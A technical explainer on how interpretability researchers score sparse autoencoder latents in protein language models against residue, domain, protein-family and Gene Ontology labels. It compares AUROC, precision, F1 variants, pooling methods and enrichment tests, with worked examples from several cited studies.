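The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled residue has a higher activation than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the activations matters, so they need no scaling and an outlier can't distort the AUROC.

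Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each labelled residue when residues are ranked from highest to lowest activation. It closely approximates the area under the precision-recall curve. It also depends only on the ranking, but it gives most weight to the top. A random ranking scores about the share of residues that carry the label.

The correlation between activation and label is highest when the latent has the same positive value on all labelled residues and zero elsewhere, and random activations give 0 on average. Multiplying all activations by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, but changing their relative sizes can. A latent that ranks every labelled residue above every unlabelled one therefore still has a lower correlation if its activations on labelled residues vary widely.

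The measures behave differently when concepts are rare. This example again uses the invented latent, with its 100 labelled residues among 9,900 unlabelled ones. It then adds more unlabelled residues, on which the latent is active at the same rate as on the original 9,900. The table groups activations at the five thresholds and uses the midpoint of each group to calculate the correlation.

| Unlabelled residues | AUROC | Average precision | Correlation | Best F1 | Best threshold |
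|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 99,000 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| 990,000 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

AUROC stays at 0.97 throughout because it compares true and false positive rates, which have not changed. In the last row, though, a threshold of 0.5 marks 800 unlabelled residues and 72 labelled ones, so someone using the latent to find new instances would be wrong 11 times out of 12. The other measures reflect this. The best threshold also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the threshold that a sweep selects depends on how common the concept is in the sample as well as on the latent.

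Real concepts are often this rare. In the zinc-binding data Liu and colleagues use, 7,731 residues bind zinc and 467,184 do not, so 1.6% are positive. The share would be lower in a random sample of Swiss-Prot, because the proteins in this dataset were chosen for binding zinc.

Hou and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a latent's activation separates residues inside a motif from those outside it. Across the 270 motifs, the best latent for each has a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard sparse autoencoder of the same size. Picking the best of 40,960 latents raises both figures, so the difference between them is more informative than either one.

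One of their latents matches 17 different motifs at an AUROC above 0.9, and all 17 lie at the very end of the protein chain. The latent is active there in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so it seems to respond to something more general than any of the 17 motifs. Measuring precision over a random sample of proteins would have revealed this, which AUROC can miss.

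Yu and Olson also use AUROC, on each latent's mean activation over a whole protein. Their two classes are the same size, so rarity isn't a problem. The Mann–Whitney U test gives the significance of an AUROC, because AUROC equals the U statistic divided by the number of pairs with one member from each class. After correcting for testing 12,288 latents, they found about 340 significant ones at one layer, with a highest AUROC of 0.82.

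Average precision is the natural choice when few residues are active, as in Setlur and colleagues' geometric test. The test needs no threshold on the classifier's output, but it does need one on the latent to define which residues count as active, since this is what the classifier predicts.

Liu and colleagues report AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for classifiers built on many latents, along with Fmax, a protein-level F1 at the best threshold. Their autoencoder, trained with Gene Ontology labels, has a higher AUROC than a linear classifier on the raw ESM-2 vectors (0.797 vs. 0.751) but a lower AUPRC (0.487 vs. 0.522).

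Correlation suits targets that are not yes-or-no. Hou and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to compare activations with the measured effect of mutating each residue in 177 experiments. The median correlation for the best latent in each experiment is 0.41.

Jedryszek and Crook took 17 latents that a language model had judged coherent and correlated each one's activation with the presence of the amino acid it most often responds to. Seven latents had correlations between 0.53 and 0.98, and these respond to their amino acid widely, though strongly in some places and weakly in others. The other ten had correlations between 0.02 and 0.18, and covered at most 18% of their amino acid's occurrences even at a threshold of 0.3 of the maximum activation.

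These ten latents included all five tied to functional sites, despite a correlation of 0.02. One of the five is active on the histidine of the His-Arg-Asp motif, which protein kinases carry at their catalytic site. It was active on nine of the 23 such motifs in the data, and on no other histidine in proteins with the motif. It scores close to zero against the label "histidine" because it is inactive on nearly all histidines. A threshold-free score removes the arbitrary cut-off on the latent, but a latent narrower than its label still scores badly.

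## Scoring a latent residue by residue

Once every residue has a label and every latent has a threshold, computing F1 only requires counting residues. The score is easy to interpret when the latent and the label cover about the same stretch of the chain, but in ESM-2 they often don't. A domain label can run for hundreds of residues, while a latent that responds to the domain may be active on only two of them.

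### Where the plain score fails

Simon and Zou describe an extreme case, latent f/7653 in their dictionary for layer 4. It is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, the kind of domain that covers residues 109 to 288 of XerC. Their test proteins include 45 tyrosine recombinases. In these, the latent is active on two residues of every domain and nowhere outside it, which gives a precision of 1. All the other residues of each domain count as misses, so recall is only 0.011:

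F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

The latent is active on two residues per domain and has a recall of 0.011, so the domains are about 180 residues long, the same length as XerC's. The 45 domains then have about 8,100 labelled residues in total, and the latent is active on 90 of them. The other 8,010 or so count as false negatives, although the latent is active in every recombinase in the set.

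The score is low because the latent covers fewer residues than the annotated region. If a latent is active on k residues of a region of L residues and nowhere else, its precision is 1, its recall is k/L, and its F1 is 2k/(k + L). A latent active on two residues of a six-residue region has an F1 of 0.5, which is the match cut-off. To exceed the cut-off in a domain of 180 residues, the latent would have to cover more than 60 of them. A latent for the catalytic tyrosine alone could therefore never match the domain label, however reliably it picked out recombinases.

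### Counting regions for recall

Simon and Zou's remedy is to keep counting residues for precision but to count regions for recall:

precision = labelled residues where the latent is active / all residues where the latent is active

domain-adjusted recall = labelled regions with at least one active residue / all labelled regions

F1 is still the harmonic mean of the two.

Latent f/7653 is active somewhere in each of the 45 domains, so its domain-adjusted recall is 45/45 and its F1 rises from 0.02 to 1.0. Its precision is perfect on those 45 proteins, but any activity in an unrelated protein would lower it if precision were computed over all 25,000 test proteins.

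For a label whose regions are each one residue long, such as an active site, the two kinds of recall are the same. The adjustment can raise the score more when regions are longer. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same mixed score, citing the mismatch between precise activations and broad Swiss-Prot annotations.

The table compares f/7653 with four invented latents, all scored on 45 domains of 180 residues each.

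| Where the latent is active | Precision | Recall by residue | Plain F1 | Recall by region | Domain-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 residues of every domain (f/7653) | 1.00 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every residue of every domain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every residue of 15 domains, none of the other 30 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 residues of every domain, and as many elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
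| Every residue of every domain, and as many elsewhere | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The plain score is 0.02 for both f/7653 and a latent that is wrong half the time, but the adjusted score separates them clearly. The adjusted score still penalises a latent that is inactive in two thirds of the domains, which is the kind of miss a biologist would care about.

### Are latents finer than annotations?

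Simon and Zou accept the mixed score because they found latents much more specific than many of the concepts. A domain contains many physically different parts, and they consider it unfair to penalise a latent for responding to only one. For example, three of their latents with similar dictionary directions respond to the binding site of protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One is active on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, and the others on different regions near the loop.

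Setlur and colleagues compared the four latents that share the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" on proteins they had in common. The active residues did not overlap at all in 80.6% of cases. They also tested all latents that share an InterPro label, calling two latents distinguishable if their geometric classifiers relied on clearly different measurements of the protein's shape. By this test, 59% of these latents were distinguishable at layer 2, 78% at layer 4 and 69% at layer 6. This is weaker evidence of separation than the overlap figure, because two classifiers can rely on different measurements while predicting activity in the same place.

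Small coverage is not peculiar to f/7653 or to ESM-2. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B, a text language model, further trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about protein function. Its developers then trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the model's internal representation of the protein. Most of the latents they could label responded to a protein family or domain and were active on only a few residues of each member.

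If a concept is divided among several latents, they should predict it better together than any one does alone. Jedryszek and colleagues found this in Boltz-1. In the part of the model that processes the sequence, a classifier using all the latents reached about 97% of the F1 of a classifier using the raw activation vectors. The best single latents did much worse. For strands, the best one had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for the raw vectors. This is consistent with latents representing parts of a concept, but it would also happen if many latents each carried a weak, noisy version of the whole concept.

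This is a good argument against giving f/7653 an F1 of 0.02, but a weaker one for naming the latent after the domain. If latents are finer than annotations, an accurate description of f/7653 is "two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains", and a score of 1.0 against "Tyr recombinase" suggests a broader name than the activations justify.

### What the adjusted score leaves out

The first two rows of the table have the same adjusted F1, although one latent is active on 90 labelled residues and the other on 8,100. The score doesn't measure how much of an annotated region a latent covers, so a score near 1 for a domain could come from a latent that marks the domain's boundaries, its catalytic site or one buried glycine. This matters when using the latent to annotate new proteins, because activity on two residues indicates that a domain is present but not where it starts or ends.

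Another difficulty with the mixed score is that a region with 180 active residues counts 180 times towards precision but only once towards recall. Stray activations can then have little effect on the score of a wide latent. Suppose a latent covers all 200 residues of each of 10 domains, and is also active on a single residue in each of 500 unrelated proteins. Its precision is 2,000/2,500, or 0.80, and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.89. Yet only 10 of the 510 proteins in which it is active have the domain. A latent that marks just one residue per domain, with the same 500 stray residues, is an equally poor guide to which proteins contain the domain, but its precision is 0.02 and its F1 is 0.04.

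Region recall is also easy to obtain by chance. If a latent is active at random on a share q of residues, the probability that it hits a region of L residues at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^L

A latent that fired at random on about 1% of residues, the rate Setlur and colleagues report, would hit 1% of single-residue sites, 18% of 20-residue regions and 84% of 180-residue domains. Real activations tend to come in runs, which lowers these figures, but a recall of 0.84 on a long domain is still much weaker evidence than the same recall on an active site. Scores for long and short concepts are therefore not directly comparable, even within the same study.

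The score therefore depends mainly on precision to rule out random latents, and precision can do that only if the sample includes many proteins without the concept. If the 45 recombinases resemble XerC, 60% of their residues lie in the domain. On these proteins alone, the random latent would have a precision of 0.60, a region recall of 0.84 and an adjusted F1 of 0.70, easily enough to count as a match. In a sample of 25,000 proteins of that length, the same 45 domains make up about 0.1% of all residues, and the random latent's F1 falls to 0.002. Simon and Zou score latents on the large sample, so random activity does not undermine their results for rare domains. Applying their formula only to proteins known to contain the domain would give almost any latent a high score.

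### The score of a latent that is always active

A latent can also score well on a common concept without responding to it at all. Take N residues, of which a share p carry the label, and a latent that is active on every one. It has pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and no false negatives. Its precision is p and its recall is 1, by residue or by region, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This score is a floor because any latent can reach it by being active everywhere, with no information about the concept. It equals 0.5, the usual cut-off for a match, when 4p = 1 + p, or p = 1/3, which means that a third of the residues carry the label.

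For a rarer concept, a latent with full recall needs a precision of at least 1/3 to reach 0.5. Dividing 1/3 by p gives the required enrichment, which is how many times more common the label must be among the latent's active residues than in the whole sample. The table uses measured shares for helices and strands from Jedryszek and colleagues, who looked at unannotated residues. The measured shares for binding and modification sites come from *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of machine learning for interpreting genetic variants. The last row is the rarest active-site label that Simon and Zou's filter allows, with 11 residues in a sample of about 7.5 million.

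| Concept | Share of residues (p) | F1 of an always-active latent | Enrichment needed for an F1 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 36% | 0.53 | none |
| Strand | 10% | 0.18 | 3.3 times |
| Binding site | 4.8% | 0.09 | 7 times |
| Modification site | 0.8% | 0.02 | 42 times |
| Rarest active-site label | 0.00015% | 0.000003 | about 227,000 times |

A cut-off of 0.5 is thus no test at all for helices with complete labels, and an extremely demanding one for a rare active site. A high score on a rare site can't come from the floor, though it may still owe something to the small number of examples. (Missing labels lower p, so the floor for helices in Swiss-Prot is below 0.53.)

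The floor changes how scores for different concepts compare. In Boltz-1, the best latent for helices has a higher F1 than the best one for strands (0.73 against 0.51), but it is only 0.20 above its floor, while the strand latent is 0.33 above its own. As a share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, the two are nearly equal, at 0.43 for helices and 0.40 for strands. These figures are approximate because the proportions of helix and strand come from a smaller set of proteins than the scores do.

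Simon and Zou's neuron baseline rules out the worst effect the floor could have had on their matches, which would come from a concept that covered much more than a third of the residues. At a threshold of 0, the rescaled neurons are active almost everywhere, so all 320 in each layer would have matched such a concept. At most 46 neurons in any layer matched a concept, so none of the 433 concepts can have been that common.

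A concept can be below that limit and still be easy to match. One candidate is "Disordered", the label for stretches of protein without a fixed structure, which is among the few concepts that both latents and single neurons match. If it covered 20% of residues, the floor would be 0.33, and a latent with full recall would reach 0.5 with a precision only 1.7 times the background rate. High recall by region would also be easy to reach. A latent active at random on 5% of residues would hit at least one residue in 92% of 50-residue disordered stretches. A score just above 0.5 on this label is therefore much weaker evidence than the same score on "Tyr recombinase".

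Researchers have several ways to guard against the floor:

- Jedryszek and Crook discard latents with an activation density above 0.85 when they choose which ones to describe. This removes the nearly always-active latents but doesn't solve the problem for common concepts. A latent active at random on 84% of residues would pass the filter and still have a plain F1 of 0.50 for helices. Subtracting the score from shuffled labels, as they do in their benchmark, deals with the floor directly.
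- Setlur and colleagues need a guard more than most, because they score each InterPro entry only on sampled proteins that carry it. For a domain like XerC's, p is then 0.60 and the floor is 0.75. Their shuffling test takes care of the always-active latent, since shuffling its active residues changes nothing and the real score can't exceed the shuffled ones. A significant result can still be only slightly above a high floor, so the size of the gap matters too.
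- In *RumiFold*, the bar is an untrained dictionary of equal size, and a trained latent receives a label only when it scores higher on held-out proteins. The bar is then higher for common concepts and lower for rare ones. Of the latents in the model's final version, 13.7% passed, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

The untrained dictionary also improves on the formula by offering the same number of latents to choose from, so the comparison allows for some of the luck in picking the best one.

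### Specific and general detectors

Precision becomes more informative when several latents match one concept. TonB-dependent receptors are transporters in the outer membrane of bacteria that include a β-barrel, a sheet of strands rolled into a cylinder. Many other outer-membrane proteins also have β-barrels, but the Swiss-Prot concept "TBDR beta-barrel" covers only those of TonB-dependent receptors. Simon and Zou found a cluster of three latents that matched this concept, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611.

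All three latents have high recall, so the differences come mainly from precision. If recall is exactly 1, precision equals F1/(2 − F1), which gives the following estimates.

| Domain-adjusted F1 | Precision if recall is 1 | What activates the latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 (f/1503) | 0.996 | TonB-dependent receptors |
| 0.793 | 0.66 | β-barrels more broadly |
| 0.611 | 0.44 | β-barrels more broadly |

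More than half of the active residues of the lowest-scoring latent lie outside the labelled barrels. Simon and Zou found other kinds of β-barrel among the proteins that most strongly activated the two broader latents, so missing labels for TonB-dependent receptors are not the main explanation. These two latents seem to detect a more general structure well and to score lower because the label is narrower. The ranking might well be reversed against a label for all β-barrels, with f/1503 losing recall on every barrel that is not a TonB-dependent receptor.

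F1 alone would not have led to this conclusion, because it does not distinguish a latent that is broader than the label from one that is narrower. A latent with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 1 is broader and scores 0.611. A latent with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.44 gets the same score, but it would respond only to a subtype of TonB-dependent receptor.

Even the score of 0.998 does not show what f/1503 responds to within the barrel protein. In Simon and Zou's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described this latent as active on the outward-facing loops where the transporters bind their cargo. When the model used that description to predict the latent's strongest activation in other proteins, its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.73. This tests how well the description predicts which proteins activate the latent, but only indirectly tests whether the loops are the right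 location. If the description is correct, a latent that is active mainly on the loops between the strands received an almost perfect score for "TBDR beta-barrel".

### Alternatives to a single score

The simplest improvement is to report precision and recall separately. Jedryszek and colleagues did this and saw that recall was usually higher than precision, a pattern that a combined score would have hidden. This led them to ask whether the low precision came from the model or from the labels, and they found that many apparent errors were helices missing from Swiss-Prot. One of their strand classifiers has an F1 of 0.78 and a precision of 0.93, which imply a recall of about 0.67. Almost everything it marks is a strand, but it misses about a third of the strands.

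Another candidate is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of residues that are both active and labelled by the number that are active, labelled or both. It suits two spans that should coincide. When all residues are pooled, it equals F1/(2 − F1), where F1 is plain F1, so the two measures rank latents in the same order. For f/7653 the index is 0.011. Overlap is more useful for comparing latents with one another, as Setlur and colleagues did to show that latents with the same label were active in different places.

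A compromise is to require more than one active residue before a region counts as found, such as 10% or half of the region's residues. At 10%, f/7653 would need to be active on 18 residues of a 180-residue domain, and its recall would drop from 1 to 0. The required share is arbitrary, but raising it in steps and measuring how quickly recall falls shows how much of the region a latent covers.

A separate number, coverage, can also supply the missing information. It is the average share of a region's residues on which the latent is active, counting only regions with at least one active residue. Latent f/7653 would then have a precision of 1, a region recall of 1 and a coverage of 0.011, meaning that it is active only in tyrosine recombinase domains, in all of them, and on about one in 90 of their residues.

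Precision can also be counted by region. Each unbroken run of active residues counts as one prediction, which is correct if it touches a labelled region. In the earlier example with 10 domains and 500 stray residues, precision would be 10/510, or 0.02, for both the wide latent and the narrow one. Precision and recall then have the same unit again, but the scoring needs a new rule for gaps. A latent that is active on two separated positions in each domain produces two predictions per domain, unless the researcher merges nearby runs.

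None of these measures can make up for a label that is much wider than the latent's target. Annotations for particular kinds of residue allow a closer comparison where a database has them. In *RumiFold*, one latent responds to the histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons, with an F1 of 0.96. Others respond to cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75), to a short motif called KMSKS in the enzymes that load amino acids onto transfer RNA (0.71), and to the cysteines that hold iron–sulfur clusters (0.64). But only about one latent in a hundred was specific to a kind of residue. For the many latents that are active on a few residues in each member of a family, the proteins in which they are active may be more informative than the exact positions.

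## Matching latents to whole proteins, families and Gene Ontology terms

GO terms, EC numbers and family membership apply to whole proteins. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* describes the prediction of GO terms and EC numbers as a set of yes-or-no decisions about each protein, one per term. A latent has an activation for every residue, so researchers have to reduce these to a single value per protein, a step called pooling, before they can score the latent against such labels.

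### One value per protein

The usual summaries of a latent's activity across a protein are the maximum activation, the mean activation and the share of residues on which the latent is active. They can rank the same latents in quite different orders. The table shows three invented latents in a protein of 300 residues.

| Where the latent is active | Maximum | Mean | Share of residues |
|---|---|---|---|
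| 2 catalytic residues, at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.7% |
| 180 residues of a domain, at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 60% |
| All 300 residues, at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 100% |

Taking a latent's maximum activation across a protein suits latents that respond strongly to a small site, because one residue is enough to give the whole protein a high score. It is therefore also sensitive to stray activations, especially in long proteins. If a latent is active by chance on one residue in a thousand, it will be active somewhere in about 10% of proteins with 100 residues and about 63% of proteins with 1,000.

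The mean has the opposite weakness. If the catalytic site is in a protein of 900 residues instead of 300, the mean falls from 0.006 to 0.002, although the site is unchanged. The mean works better for latents that are active over long stretches or on a single amino acid. For example, a latent with the same activation on every glutamine has a mean proportional to the protein's glutamine content. The share of active residues behaves like the mean but ignores activation strength, so weak background activity counts as much as strong activity.

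Researchers can also average the model's vectors over the protein and run the encoder once on the result. *GOLF*, a method for predicting which variants of the protein myocilin cause disease, does this with ESM-2. This gives a different result from averaging the activations because the encoder replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a latent's weighted sum is 4 at one residue and −1 at nine others. Its activations are 4 at the first residue and zero at the rest, so their mean is 0.4. Averaging the vectors first gives a weighted sum of −0.5, so the latent is inactive. With this kind of encoder, averaging the vectors first can never give a higher value than averaging the activations, and it tends to zero out latents that respond to only a few residues.

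### The right proteins but the wrong residues

A latent can identify every protein that has a domain without being active on any of the domain's residues. In XerC, residues 89 to 108 form a linker between the two annotated domains. Suppose a latent is active on three residues of this linker in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinases in a dataset, and in no other protein. Against the residue labels for "Tyr recombinase", all 135 active residues are false positives, so precision and recall are both 0, even when recall is counted by region. Against the protein-level label, precision and recall are both 1.

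The protein-level score is the right one for finding recombinases in a new genome, but it is little help in working out what the latent responds to. The linker, the catalytic domain and the core-binding domain next to it all occur in the same proteins here, so their protein-level labels are identical and no protein-level score can separate them. The same is true of any other feature these proteins share, such as a signal peptide or a bias towards certain amino acids.

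### Family-specific latents in ESM-2

Adams and colleagues used whole-protein matching to find latents that are specific to one protein family. They worked with the version of ESM-2 that has 650 million parameters, and trained dictionaries that keep the k largest activations on a million protein sequences. Their test for each latent has four steps:

1. Group all Swiss-Prot proteins of up to 1,022 residues at 30% sequence identity, to remove close relatives, and split the remaining proteins at random into a training set and a test set.
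2. Find the protein in which the latent reaches its highest activation, and take that protein's InterPro family as the target.
3. Try thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 of the normalised activation, in steps of 0.1, and keep the one that best separates members from non-members by F1.
4. Compute the final F1 on the test set, and call the latent family-specific if it is above 0.7.

One example is a latent for the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin-like antibiotics. It is strongly active in beta-lactamases and only marginally active on similar helices in other proteins. Another latent is active on disordered stretches in proteins from many families.

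A cut-off of 0.7 is stricter than Simon and Zou's 0.5, but a latent that finds every member of its family can still pass with a precision of 0.54, so nearly half of the proteins it picks out may belong to other families. The latent may also be weakly active in most other proteins, as long as those activations stay below the chosen threshold.

Testing each latent against only one family avoids much of the inflation that comes from picking the best of hundreds of concepts. However, the choice of family then depends on a single protein. If the latent's top protein is an outlier, the latent is tested against an unrelated family and fails. InterPro's families are also nested. If a latent perfectly detects a group of related families, but the target family makes up only a third of that group, the latent's precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5, so it doesn't count as family-specific. These errors mostly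 lead to undercounting family-specific latents.

In Adams and colleagues' dictionaries of 4,096 latents with k set to 64, family-specific latents were most common in the early-to-middle layers and became rarer towards the end of the model. Latents that are active over long unbroken stretches also became rarer in later layers, where activations were typically shorter. One explanation they offer is that the last layers specialise in predicting individual amino acids, for which short and specific activations are more useful.

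Adams and colleagues tested dictionary size and k at layer 24. Larger dictionaries contained more family-specific latents, while the mix of activation patterns (single residues, short motifs, long stretches) stayed about the same. The share of family-specific latents may not have grown, though, since doubling the dictionary size would double their number even if the proportion stayed constant. Lowering k, which allows fewer active latents per residue, also produced more family-specific latents, and this result is easier to interpret because the dictionary size was fixed. Adams and colleagues suggest that family membership may be among the most useful information for rebuilding the vector, so the dictionary still encodes it when fewer latents can be active.

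They also changed the activations of family-specific latents and let ESM-2 complete its prediction. Amino acids at positions conserved across the family changed least. This fits the idea that the latents carry family information, but it is not strong evidence, because ESM-2 probably predicts conserved positions most confidently anyway, so they might change little under many kinds of disturbance. The averages also cover only 168 latents, which the team selected because more than 20% of residues stayed the same at the weakest setting.

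#### Combining many latents

Some protein-level properties depend on too many factors for one latent to match. For these, Adams and colleagues averaged every latent over the protein and trained a linear classifier or regression on the averages. These models performed about as well as those trained on the original ESM-2 vectors, and their weights showed which latents mattered.

For nuclear proteins, the top latents were active on nuclear localisation signals, the short stretches rich in lysine and arginine that direct a protein to the nucleus. For exported proteins, one top latent was active where the cell cuts off the signal peptide. Neither label specifies a position in the sequence, so the agreement with known signals is good evidence that the latents had picked up the relevant part.

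Predictors of heat stability, trained on measured melting temperatures, relied mostly on simple amino-acid statistics. At layer 24, the latents with the largest weights responded to single amino acids such as arginine and glutamine. Adams and colleagues think this explains why larger models do no better at the task. Mean pooling may have contributed to this reliance, because it turns every amino-acid latent into a measure of composition and dilutes the signal from any latent for a small stabilising site. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that averaging has known shortcomings and that other pooling methods might produce stronger associations.

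A latent can have a high weight without a clear explanation. One latent that predicted location in the cell membrane was active mainly on runs of alanine, and its relevance to membrane location is unclear.

### How Gene Ontology labels spread upwards

A specific GO term implies every broader term above it, so researchers usually add these broader terms to a protein's labels before scoring, a step called propagation.

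Positives therefore accumulate towards the top of the ontology. If a term has two narrower terms below it, with 300 and 500 proteins, and 100 proteins have both, the broader term has at least 700 proteins. The root of each branch covers every protein with any annotation in that branch. *Improving protein function prediction by learning and integrating representations of protein sequences* describes how common terms can dominate rare ones when a network learns a single representation for all of them.

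General terms are easy to match partly because they are common. A latent that is active in every protein has an F1 of 0.75 for a term that covers 60% of them, by the same formula as for residues. Crude properties of the sequence can also predict general terms. In a study of land plants, *Predictability of gene ontology slim-terms from primary structure information* found that measures of water repellency predicted transport proteins well, and electric charge predicted ribosomal proteins well. A latent for water-repellent segments could therefore match a broad transport term without any information about what the protein transports.

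### Testing for enrichment

Biologists often compare a set of proteins with GO terms by an enrichment test. The test gives the probability of finding so many proteins with the term if the set had been drawn at random. For a latent, the set might be all proteins in which it is active, or the 100 with the highest activations. Let

- N be the number of proteins in the sample,
- K the number that have the term,
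- n the number in the latent's set,
- k the number in the set that have the term.

The p-value comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from k to the smaller of n and K

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fold enrichment, (k/n) / (K/N), measures how much more common the term is in the set than in the whole sample.

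Suppose 200 of 20,000 proteins have a term, and a latent's set of 100 proteins includes 10 of them. Chance alone would give one on average, so the enrichment is tenfold, with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Yet the latent is a poor detector of the term, with a precision of 0.10, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.07. An enrichment test can establish that the two are associated, but precision and recall are needed to show whether the latent could substitute for the term.

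Scoring 10,000 latents against 5,000 terms takes 50 million tests, so about three could reach a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁸ by chance. The test also treats proteins as independent draws, so the evidence is much weaker if the 10 proteins are close relatives.

Propagation causes a different problem, because a set enriched for a broad term will often be enriched for the terms below it too. Suppose the term in the example has a parent term that covers 1,000 proteins, including 50 of the latent's 100. The parent is then also enriched tenfold. Among proteins with the parent term, 20% have the specific term, both in the whole sample and in the latent's set, so the latent's association with the parent fully explains the enrichment for the specific term. Researchers can detect this by repeating the test with the background restricted to proteins that have the parent term.

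### Gene Ontology terms and protein-level dictionaries

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) linked ESM-2 latents to GO terms in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. They trained some dictionaries on amino-acid representations and others on whole-protein representations. A latent in a protein-level dictionary has one activation per protein, so it can be compared directly with a GO term, but it has no per-residue activations to inspect.

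The team also trained transcoders, which have the same sparse structure as sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of part of a model from that part's input, instead of reconstructing their own input.

Many latents from the protein-level autoencoders were closely associated with GO terms, from general terms to very specific ones. This range is a little less surprising because annotations propagate up the GO hierarchy, so a latent that detects a specific function will usually also be enriched for the broader terms above it. A latent that represents a general function, rather than one specific function within it, should be active in proteins from several branches below the general term.

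Gujral and colleagues found latents more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons in every autoencoder and transcoder they trained, so the advantage did not depend on one lucky training run. They also had Claude describe latents automatically. In many descriptions, Claude named particular families, such as NAD kinases, or broader functions, such as methyltransferase activity and the perception of smells and tastes.

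A commentator quoted by Lius in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* criticized the use of one model to interpret another, warning that it leads to a regress in which more AI is needed to interpret each result. The objection is fair for the written descriptions but weaker for the GO associations, because the annotations exist independently of Claude and anyone can recompute the match.

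### Fmax scores the whole set of terms

F1 for a single concept shows how well one latent finds the proteins with one term. Researchers who predict protein function usually want the reverse: given one protein, how good is the full list of predicted terms? Their standard measure is Fmax. A classifier gives every term a score between 0 and 1 for every protein, and all terms that score at least t form the predicted set P_i(t) for protein i. The true set, with ancestors included, is T_i. Then

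pr(t) = average of |P_i(t) ∩ T_i| / |P_i(t)|, over proteins with at least one predicted term

rc(t) = average of |P_i(t) ∩ T_i| / |T_i|, over all proteins

Fmax = the highest value of 2 · pr(t) · rc(t) / (pr(t) + rc(t)) over all t

One threshold applies to all terms, so the scores for different terms must be comparable. Per-concept F1 doesn't require this, because each latent can have its own threshold.

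Fmax also gives a lot of credit for general terms. For example, 100 proteins might each have the same two general terms and one specific term found in no other protein. A classifier that predicts only the two general terms for every protein has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its Fmax is 0.80. Its average F1 per term is 0.02, because it scores 1 on two terms and 0 on the other 100.

*Evaluating the advancements in protein language models for encoding strategies* compares predictions for Q9BZE2, an enzyme that modifies transfer RNA. A "naive" method, which assigns the most common terms to every protein, reached an F1 of 0.389 on biological-process terms. Seven of the ten terms it predicted were correct, including "metabolic process" and "cellular process". Diamond, a program that copies annotations from similar sequences, scored 0, while a method using an older ESM model scored 0.818.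 The scores imply that the protein has 26 true terms, so the naive method's seven correct but generic terms covered over a quarter of them.

### Annotations as a training target

Liu and colleagues use GO terms to train the dictionary as well as to score it. Their ProtSAE sets aside one latent for each chosen term and leaves the remaining latents free to learn whatever helps reconstruction. The training works as follows:

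- A linear classifier learns to predict the GO terms from ESM-2's vectors, using 77,647 annotated Swiss-Prot proteins.
- Each reserved latent takes its direction in the encoder from the classifier. Reconstruction can change the size of its activations but not this direction.
- An additional penalty encourages the directions to respect relations in the GO graph, for example that one term is a subtype of another.
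- When the classifier gives a term a probability above 0.5, the training raises the corresponding latent at least to the average activation of the free latents. Without this, the reconstruction tended to ignore the reserved latents.

When a latent in an ordinary sparse autoencoder closely matches a GO term, the match is a discovery, because the training doesn't use GO terms. ProtSAE, however, trains its reserved latents to match specific terms. A high score for one of these latents shows that a linear classifier can extract the term from ESM-2's vectors, but not that ESM-2 represents the term as a separate direction or that a dictionary would find it without supervision.

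When Liu and colleagues used the reconstruction error to adjust the reserved directions as well as the others, reconstruction improved slightly but AUROC for the GO terms fell sharply. The directions that best reconstruct the vectors evidently differ from those that best predict GO terms.

The linear classifier on raw ESM-2 vectors is therefore a more informative comparison than an ordinary autoencoder, which is trained without the labels. Liu and colleagues report the following averages over the three GO branches. Smin measures the information in missed and wrongly predicted terms at the best threshold, with more weight on specific terms, so lower values are better.

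| Method | Fmax | Smin |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder keeping the k largest activations | 0.444 | 22.7 |
| Linear classifier on ESM-2 vectors | 0.537 | 20.9 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 20.9 |

ProtSAE has a higher Fmax than the linear classifier but the same Smin. Smin gives less credit for general terms, so the improvement in Fmax may come mainly from those terms.

The team also scored single latents on 15 GO terms, using 5,000 proteins with the term and 5,000 without it for each. ProtSAE's ten best latents per term had higher average and maximum F1 scores than those of the other autoencoders. However, because half the proteins have the term, a latent active in every protein would already score 0.67. The chart of results starts at 0.65.

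Scores would also be lower on a natural sample, where fewer proteins have the term. A latent that is active in 90% of the proteins with a term and 10% of those without it has an F1 of 0.90 if half the proteins have the term, but only 0.15 if 1% do.

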